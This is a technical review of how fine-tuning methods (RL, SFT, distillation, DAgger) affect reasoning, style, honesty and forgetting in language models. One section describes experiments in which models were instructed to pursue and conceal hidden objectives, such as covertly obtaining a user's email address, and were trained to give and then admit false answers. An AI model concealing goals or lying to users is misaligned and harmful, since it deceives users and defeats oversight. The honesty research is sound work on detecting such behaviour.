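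### Whether training can reach new problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models by pass@k with large $k$ to find out whether RL lets a model solve new problems. On mathematics, code and visual problems, RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, the share of problems solved in 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its RL-trained version. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

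A distilled model, by contrast, did better than its base model throughout the range of $k$. DeepSeek had made this public model by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its reasoning model R1. Yue and colleagues base their conclusion about new reasoning patterns on this one model. R1 writes long reasoning traces, whereas a published human solution may contain only the result of the reasoning.

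Kim and colleagues question whether the patterns were responsible. They trained their own distilled model on a stronger model's responses, but only for questions that the base model could already answer in some of its samples. Their model became more accurate but didn't solve a wider range of problems, so they credit the public model's wider range to new knowledge. However, DeepSeek reportedly used 800,000 responses to train the public model, and their questions weren't limited in this way, so the two models may have differed in more than knowledge.

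High values of $k$ also reward guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. This is good evidence that many of the successes were real, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

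*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later papers that report RL going beyond the base model's abilities. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its intermediate reasoning was also correct, and found that RL did extend the base model's ability. Liu and colleagues found that prolonged RL uncovered strategies the base model couldn't reach. Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could combine learned skills in new ways, but remained weak on tasks that required transforming those skills.

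Ordinary RL has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome this. In Qu's digit-string experiments, RL raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which also counts against any general claim that RL can't go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues' result still applies to the models they tested, and they leave open whether much more RL would change it.

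### Starting without human solutions

DeepSeek's work on R1 popularised zero RL, which applies RL to a base model without any SFT first. There is a good argument for skipping SFT if written solutions leave out the search for an answer. SFT on such solutions could teach a model to stop searching before RL can reward it for doing so, whereas a reward for the final answer lets the model use any method. Many researchers hoped that models trained with zero RL would develop habits such as enumerating possibilities and checking their own work.

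Yue and colleagues found that base models, when sampled enough times, already wrote long, reflective solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems. RL may therefore have made this kind of reasoning more common instead of creating it. Base models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so skipping demonstrations doesn't remove human reasoning from their training. For code and visual problems, open-source developers usually start RL from instruction-tuned models, because applying RL directly to a base model is less stable and less effective there.

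### Mixing outside solutions into RL

A developer can also use demonstrations during RL. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) describes LUFFY, a method that builds on GRPO. GRPO is a form of RL that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In ordinary GRPO, the model might write eight responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation, but LUFFY does not.) If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

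LUFFY replaces one of the model's eight attempts at a problem with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. If the model's other seven attempts all fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the outside solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/8. The outside solution's advantage falls to 3/8 if four of the seven succeed, and to zero if all seven do. The model therefore imitates the outside solution most when it can't solve the problem itself.

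The advantage sets the overall strength of the imitation, but LUFFY also weights each token of the outside solution. RL methods usually correct for off-policy data by dividing the model's probability for a token by the source's probability. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, partly so that they could use existing datasets. This would also allow the use of human solutions, whose token probabilities are unknown. The weight is then the model's own probability $p$, and the push on the token's logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$. For a token with $p = 0.001$, this factor is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 in SFT.

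So the model would mostly ignore the steps it found surprising. Yan and colleagues saw this happen, with early gains followed by a plateau. To give those steps more weight, they replace $p$ with $f(p) = p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the push to

$$A \cdot \frac{0.1\,p(1-p)}{(p+0.1)^2},$$

where $A$ is the advantage. For $p = 0.001$, the fraction is about 0.01, ten times larger than before but still about a hundred times smaller than in SFT. It is largest at about $p = 0.08$. LUFFY therefore learns most from steps the model considers unlikely but possible, and learns only slowly from those it would almost never take.

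Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways on problems for which they had correct R1 solutions. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks and on tests of general and scientific knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL on the model's own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 |
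| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, longer training | 50.4 | 61.8 |

Adding outside solutions to RL raised mathematics scores by 4.6 points, but raised scores on the other benchmarks by only 0.5 points in the standard run. The 6.2-point gain that the paper highlights on those other benchmarks is relative to an earlier method by other researchers. SFT followed by RL also improved mathematics, but scored 12.5 points lower than RL alone on the other benchmarks. The way the model uses demonstrations seems to matter more here than whether it sees them at all.

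Llama-3.1-8B provides the clearest evidence that outside solutions can add something a model's own samples miss. On a set of hard problems, its rewards collapsed to zero when it trained only on its own samples, but rose steadily when LUFFY added outside demonstrations. The demonstrations got learning started where the model succeeded too rarely on its own. The model might still have found some of these solutions in a few thousand attempts, in which case LUFFY shortened the search.

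### Memorising and generalising

Another objection to demonstrations is that a model trained on them learns particular solutions instead of a method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. RL generalised to variants with different rules or visual appearance, while SFT tended to memorise its training data and did poorly on the variants. But SFT was still essential before RL, because it stabilised the format of the model's output.

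Hou and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one give SFT less data than RL. In their experiments, RL on Qwen2.5-7B used eight sampled solutions to each mathematics problem. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL on mathematics but did worse on twelve other reasoning tasks. On those tasks, training on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B worked less well than training on solutions from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL. The best training set took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

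They then increased the number of solutions. With about 39,000 correct ones, as many as RL had produced during training, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. After they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers, SFT matched RL, which fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that such solutions can be useful. At this size, a mixture with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy did better than RL. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5, so it is safer to say that SFT can match RL than that it can beat it.

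The reply shows that poor generalisation isn't inherent to SFT. It gives less support for using human solutions. Models wrote all the training data, and the most useful source was a model already trained with RL, so the SFT-trained model's results came partly from RL. Matching the full amount of data took about 138,000 solutions, or several per problem, whereas MATH has one human solution for each of its 7,500 training problems.

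Some of the apparent failure to generalise may again come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in which most questions have ten options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Guessing would score about 10%, so the drop to 1.1% almost certainly means that the scorer couldn't parse most of the answers. The RL-trained model scored 45.7%, and part of its advantage may be that it still gave answers in the expected format.

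The choice of problems matters too, since GRPO learns only from those the model sometimes solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes RL's advantage in vision-language models to this implicit filtering, which favours problems of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they removed the problems that the model had never solved during RL, SFT generalised better on the remaining 10,000 or so than on the full set of about 15,000, so demonstrations of the hardest problems seem to have hurt generalisation.

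The length of training can also change the result. According to *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems peaks early in SFT and then declines, and later RL mostly restores what the model lost. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance drops and then recovers when SFT on long reasoning traces continues for longer. These patterns could be different stages of the same run, and either one makes it risky to judge SFT from a single checkpoint.

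Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in the training solutions, and it listed 138. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them. People might be a good source of unusual methods, but a dataset with one solution per problem would include each of them only a few times. Hou and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, SFT generalises to methods that are common enough in its data and does poorly on very rare ones. That model starts with each clue in a problem already linked to the right answer, so the proof is about eliciting methods the model already has and doesn't cover teaching it new ones.

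## Style, instruction following and honesty

If someone asks a base model when the 14:40 arrives, it might continue with another exam question, because pretraining text contains many lists of questions, even though it may be able to work out the time. Fine-tuning can change which of its possible responses a model usually gives, and human-written responses seem easiest to replace when this is the goal. But in a recent experiment on honesty, training on answers the model would rarely or never produce had effects that training on its own answers did not.

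### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if fine-tuning only teaches a model which format to use with the knowledge it already has, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, nearly all written by people. The set included 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 200 responses that they wrote themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the responses uniform. For example, they used only highly rated Stack Exchange answers and discarded any in the first person.

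Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA, trained on a thousand human responses, to a copy of the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 responses from an OpenAI model. However, the way the human responses were selected may explain much of this difference. In a separate test, ChatGPT rated a smaller model's responses half a point higher, on a six-point scale, when it was trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than when it was trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones, although people wrote both sets.

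LIMA could plan trips and speculate about alternative history after seeing only a handful of examples of each format. Most of the facts it used must have come from pretraining, which is good evidence for part of the hypothesis. But the small number of examples doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add facts, because the responses contain about 685,000 tokens, or roughly 170 kilobytes of information at two bits per token.

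Zhou and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that people had to write the examples, because it didn't include a copy of the base model trained on the model's own responses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to URIAL, a prompt that gets a base model to follow instructions. A developer could use such a prompt to sample responses and then train on them, so people might only need to write the few examples in the prompt.

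Refusals may need more outside information. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of declining all or part of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. A few examples can show a model how to refuse, but the developer decides which requests it should refuse, and the model can't learn that by sampling its own outputs.

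### Style without ability

Crowd workers' ratings are a weak test of what a model has learned. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote the responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

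The trained models learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, an untrained LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most training and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. But their accuracy on knowledge, coding and problem-solving benchmarks stayed flat or fell. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

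| Training responses, all from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers | 22 | 27 |

Natural Questions requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose points even when its answers contain the right facts. The short answers may have helped partly by teaching the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks caused the declines. The table is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the models gained or lost, but the lack of improvement on the other benchmarks still supports the distinction between style and ability.

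LIMA's comparisons with other models also relied on crowd workers, who can miss errors in a confident answer. Its 43% against GPT-4 is therefore better evidence of how its responses read than of its ability. The imitation models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text, so a model can learn this kind of behaviour without human-written targets.

### Measuring how much a model needs

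Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance on specific tasks kept rising, following a power law, and they call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in their study, formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. Similarly, in the 2026 paper's own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, a little SFT on the form of a solution was enough to teach it, and RL then improved the reasoning.

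*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that SFT mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, but *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than that evidence suggests.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested their shortest-program version of the hypothesis on real models. When a program contains training examples, they compress the examples using the model's own predictions, so each takes up roughly as many bits as its surprisal. A response the model would probably have written anyway therefore adds little to the program's length.

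Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. The shortest programs were mostly prompts. A few hundred bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have come from pretraining.

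Instruction following was no simpler than mathematics. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached its best score with about 5 million bits on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 25 million on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. This counts against treating instruction following as superficial style, although best scores on two different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Both figures are also only upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist.

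The program's length also does not reflect the work of finding the program. If a developer tests thousands of prompts against human-written answers and keeps the best one, only that prompt counts toward the length. A short program shows that the model needed little information, but the developer may have needed many human responses to identify it.

### Training a model to admit false answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to try to make models more likely to report information they already have but conceal. Each training example is a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the user asks a factual question and the model gives a right or wrong answer. In the second, the user asks whether that answer was true, and the model answers truthfully.

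They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Pairing each question with each of its answers gave 770 examples. The replies in the second turn came from a small set of stock sentences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the model's side of both turns, so it learned both to give false answers and to admit them.

The tests were very different from the training. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) gave the model a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep this secret. The researchers then questioned the model and scored its answers with F1, which is 1 only if the model always confesses when it has a hidden objective and never when it doesn't. The untrained model always denied having one and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. Further questioning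 recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model.

The order to conceal was in the system prompt, so a model could also confess because it had become less likely to follow system prompts. When system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

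When the researchers trained only on the admissions, and not on the false answers in the first turn, the model revealed no details of its objective on any task. But training on the false answers also led the model to answer 39% of new questions of the same kind falsely. It did not get significantly worse on three harder benchmarks.

### Own errors and supplied errors

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li described an attempt to remove this drawback in a post on the forum LessWrong. They tried to train GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes that it already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and kept the questions that the model got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained one copy of the model on its own wrong answers and another on wrong options that hadn't appeared in the ten samples. The questions and format were the same, so only the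 source of the wrong answers differed.

(The two studies use "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues call false answers on-policy if the model learns to produce them during training. Chaurasia and colleagues call the supplied answers off-policy because the untrained model doesn't produce them.)

Ten samples can't establish that the model never chooses the supplied answers, although the post describes them that way. An option the model picks 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of not appearing in ten samples. Most of the supplied answers were probably rare, but some may have been ordinary mistakes.

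To test honesty under pressure, they wrote a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked it whether the answer was true. Discrimination is the percentage of wrong answers the model said were false minus the percentage of right answers it said were false. The table also shows how often each copy gave wrong answers to factual questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

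| | Trained on supplied errors | Trained on its own errors | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under the strongest pressure | 48 | 5 | about 5 |
| Wrong factual answers | 48% | 11% | 9% |

Without any pressure, all three models reliably admitted wrong answers. When told only to defend the answer, both trained copies still admitted wrong answers reliably, but the untrained model did not. The trained copies differed from each other only under the instruction to conceal. That test used 100 questions, so the scores are rough, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The copy trained on supplied errors also did much better on the hidden-objective tasks, where it was the only one that reliably revealed its objective under open-ended questioning.

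The post's summary gives the untrained model's factual error rate as essentially 0%, but its results section gives 9%, and the post doesn't explain the difference. The test used only questions that this model had answered correctly, so the 0% may reflect how the questions were chosen, and the 9% may come from asking them again. If 9% is the right baseline, training on the model's own errors raised the error rate by only about two percentage points.

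The zero-gradient identity would suggest that training on the model's own wrong answers does little harm. The model was already wrong in 20% to 60% of its attempts at the training questions, so a training set with equal numbers of its own right and wrong answers is close to what it was already producing. The model therefore has little to learn from the first turn. The supplied errors were mostly ones the model was unlikely to produce, so training on them changed it much more.

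### Two explanations that failed

One possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them doesn't teach it to be honest. To test this, Chaurasia and colleagues made two sets of the model's own wrong answers to equally difficult questions. The model gave the answers in one set 13% of the time on average, and those in the other 65% of the time. If belief were the problem, training on the 13% set should have worked better. Instead, copies of the model trained on each set did about equally well at admitting hidden objectives, and both did far worse than the copy trained on supplied errors.

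They also considered whether training on its own errors had only taught the model to reject its own answers. In that case, it should have accepted wrong answers from elsewhere, but both copies rejected 89% of those. The copy trained on its own errors also rejected more of its own wrong answers (47%, compared with 27% for the other copy), even though its honesty transferred less well.

They tentatively suggest that honesty transfers when the model's reports agree with what it believes. In an earlier experiment that supports this, Li and colleagues used hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, removed most of the improvement in honesty. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the improvement.

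This is hard to reconcile with the failed test of belief strength. Perhaps what matters is whether the model gives an answer any credence at all, since it sometimes gave even the 13% answers. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish an answer the model gives no credence from one that comes from outside the model.

Differences in obedience are another possible explanation. Li and colleagues concluded that training on false answers had made the model less obedient to its system prompt. The later study also put the orders to conceal in the model's instructions, so a less obedient copy would look more honest. The post doesn't report how obedient each copy was.

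The results come from one closed model and largely one random seed, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model's internals to check the explanations. The factual test used only copies trained on free-form answers. The main limitation for the question of human-written responses is that the supplied errors came from a multiple-choice list. The results show that outside answers can change behaviour in ways that a model's own answers do not, but a person's response differs from a wrong multiple-choice option in much more than its source.

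### What this means for on-policy training

Other research on honesty and safety gives reasons to prefer on-policy data. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave consistently across paired prompts, for example to prevent flattery and jailbreaks. They report that SFT on responses generated in advance tends to teach the surface form of the training data, while on-policy training improves safety with little loss of ability. A post by Anthropic suggests that off-policy lies may teach lie detectors the wrong features, causing them to generalise badly. By contrast, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector reduced deception under certain conditions, including off-policy training.

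The self-report experiments complicate the preference for a model's own samples because the data that did the least damage also had the least effect on honesty. One reason for using these samples is that they change the model less, but this is a disadvantage when the developer wants a large change. The damage matters less in a copy used only to question other models, which doesn't need to be good at answering trivia. Li and colleagues tried this by having the trained copy answer questions about transcripts from the untrained model. It still did much better than the untrained model, but revealed fewer details and was more easily misled by a decoy objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest behaviour in a small set of extra weights, which the developer switches off during normal use.

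Honesty training may also work without teaching a model to give false answers. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models in five settings where they often lied, and fine-tuned them on unrelated data. The best results came from training them to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with a suitable prompt.

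This suggests that honesty training works best in situations where the model would otherwise be dishonest. Supplied false answers may create such situations, because the model learns to say things it has reason to think are false and can then confess to this, whereas the model's own mistakes are mostly honest. If this is right, the supplied answers helped because of the situation they put the model in. A developer might then get the same benefit by choosing better prompts and training on the model's own honest responses to them.

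## Distribution shift: forgetting and errors that build up

In the honesty experiments, the supplied errors changed the model most and did the most damage to its factual answers. Researchers usually attribute such damage to distribution shift, a difference between the text a model trains on and the text it produces or is given in use. Training on human-written responses involves two such differences, which cause different problems.

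One distribution shift is between the person's response and what the model would have written. If a model always gives times in digits, SFT on "Quarter past four" has to change the model's weights to make those words likely. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so this usually causes forgetting, where the model gets worse at things it could already do.

The other problem, which Thinking Machines described, is that the model trains on the person's partial responses but in use has to continue its own. Suppose it begins with a wrong time, "Ten past four". The person never gave a wrong time, so the training data has no example of what to write next (ideally a correction), and the model may go on to justify its answer. The two problems can occur separately. A person who wrote exactly as the model does would cause little forgetting, but would still never show it how to recover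 from a mistake.

### Errors that build up

Robotics researchers studied partial responses long before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that takes $T$ steps, each costing at most 1. In the situations the expert gets into, it disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$. Its expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

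$$T^2\epsilon.$$

For a language model, a step is a token. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 10.

The bound contains $T^2$ because one early mistake can spoil every later step. The learner has about a 10% chance of making a mistake somewhere in 100 steps. If it never recovers, a mistake ruins about 50 steps on average, so the expected cost is about 5. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives 4.7 for these numbers. The bound is about twice the cost in these two cases, but the cost does grow with $T^2$.

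Their other bound is for a learner that can recover. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets *itself* into, the extra cost is at most

$$uT\epsilon.$$

With $u = 1$ and the same numbers, that is 0.1 instead of 10. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations. Reaching 0.001 is harder there, because a learner that errs once in a thousand steps while following the expert's path may err far more often after leaving it.

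Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to get there:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's action in each situation.
2. The learner performs the task, and the developer records every situation it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. The expert says what they would do in each of those situations.
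4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains the learner again on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for many rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation set.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. With enough data and a suitable loss function, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the best version's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$ but could easily be larger than 0.1. The term $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if no policy the learner can represent does well in all of them.

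DAgger keeps the expert's answers as targets and changes only the situations in which the expert gives them. In one test of DAgger, a person supplied the steering actions for a car in a racing game. For a language model, a person would have to read thousands of half-finished responses and continue each one, which would be very expensive. A stronger model can do this cheaply because it gives a probability for every possible next token after any text. Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation is based on this idea.

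### When length stops mattering

The $T^2$ bound applies when every step has its own loss. The train question has one answer, which is either right or wrong, so a response's total loss is at most 1. The bound for plain imitation then falls to $T\epsilon$, or 0.1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation can do better even when every step counts, provided the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss. The older analysis starts with an error rate per step and then assumes the worst about each error. Foster and colleagues analyse whole responses instead. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the extra cost is at most roughly

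$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most a response can lose in total, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length appears only through $R$. When every step counts, $R = T$ and the cost grows with $T$, not $T^2$.

To see why with the earlier numbers, suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a 100-token response, rather than at each token. Until it departs, it faces the same situations as the expert. Even if a departure ruins all 100 tokens, the expected number of ruined tokens is only 0.1. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

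Their result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, which language models do, and to be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful for human solutions that leave out the search for an answer. People also vary in what they write, and Foster and colleagues show that with such experts, error must sometimes grow with $T^2$ when every step counts, though the learner can avoid this if mistakes are recoverable.

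When Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate RL-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. Simplified language experiments gave similar but less clear results. They still expect that the instability people report in plain imitation is often real, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it. So the $T^2$ bound is a weak argument against fine-tuning language models on human responses, but a model that has only seen polished responses may still handle its own mistakes badly.

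### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Unlike errors that build up, which hurt the task the model is learning, forgetting hurts its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and RL make a model forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare the methods at equal success on the new task.

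RL left the old abilities nearly intact, even without a penalty for drifting from the base model. SFT improved the new task but weakened the old abilities, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The mathematics targets came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry targets from GPT-4o, so this is evidence about responses from outside the model in general, not human-written ones. Increasing the model's size from 3 to 14 billion parameters didn't improve the trade-off for SFT on chemistry.

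To check whether the lower scores came only from a change in answer format, they also compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT-trained model 0.56, so SFT had changed more than the format.

To find out what causes forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Over hundreds of runs with each method, the best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on the *new* task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size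 of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

A developer can measure this divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. The divergence also suggests why equally correct targets can do different amounts of damage. Suppose the network gives each even digit a probability of 0.15 for a picture of a 4, and each odd digit 0.05. If the developer labels every picture of an even digit "0", the targets are $\log_2(1/0.15)$, or about 2.7 bits, from the network's predictions. If the developer spreads the labels equally over the five even digits, the targets are only $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.4 bits, away. The other 2.3 bits come from choosing arbitrarily among correct labels. Most of the surprisal in the earlier 400-bit human response came from the same kind of choice.

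Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by running SFT on labels that were always correct and, within that constraint, as close as possible to the base network's predictions. SFT then forgot less than RL did, so it doesn't have to cause more forgetting if its targets are close enough to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to where it started. Real neural networks don't meet the proof's conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. In later work on self-distillation, Shenfeld tries to derive targets closer to the model from a demonstration.

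### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution it averages over. Suppose a person answers the train question "16:15" half the time and "Quarter past four" the other half. Model A writes "16:15" 99% of the time and "Quarter past four" 1% of the time. Model B writes each answer 40% of the time and mixes them up as "16:quarter" the other 20%.

The forward divergence averages over the person's answers, so it is large if the model rarely writes something the person often does. It is about 2.3 bits for model A and 0.3 for model B. The reverse divergence averages over the model's answers, so it is large if the model writes things the person wouldn't. It is about 0.9 bits for model A and infinite for model B, because model B sometimes writes "16:quarter" and the person never does. Forward divergence favours a model that covers everything the person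 writes, at the risk of some nonsense, while reverse divergence favours one that writes only what the person would, though it may leave out half of it.

SFT minimises the forward divergence from the source of the demonstrations. RL with a penalty for drifting minimises the reverse divergence from the reweighted base model $q^*$. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the difference down to where the samples come from: the target distribution in forward divergence, and the model itself in reverse. (Shenfeld and colleagues also call their predictor forward divergence, but they measure it from the base model to the trained one.)

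*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that RL forgets less than SFT, though one might expect the opposite because reverse divergence tolerates dropping things. The study trained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown. The SFT targets were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the loss is the average fall on the others, which included mathematics and safety tests, both in percentage points.

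| Model and method | IFEval gain / loss | MMLU gain / loss | Countdown gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT learned more than RL on instruction following but forgot far more in every case. Removing the drift penalty from RL made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval, and a simpler RL method learned less but forgot little. Chen and colleagues concluded that RL forgets less because it uses on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion from two findings. RL still forgot little when it didn't use wrong answers, and adding wrong answers to off-policy training didn't prevent forgetting.

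To explain why the usual expectation fails, Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, one representing old abilities and another the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and minimising the reverse divergence lost slightly more of the overlap with the old curve than minimising the forward divergence did (0.70 compared with 0.64). When the model already had a second curve partway to the new task, minimising the reverse divergence moved that curve and left the old one almost unchanged. Minimising the forward divergence took probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

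A language model has many behaviours, so the second case is probably more realistic. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, reverse divergence also began to cause forgetting. RL's advantage may therefore be greatest when the model can already do something close to the new task, which is also when human responses are least necessary.

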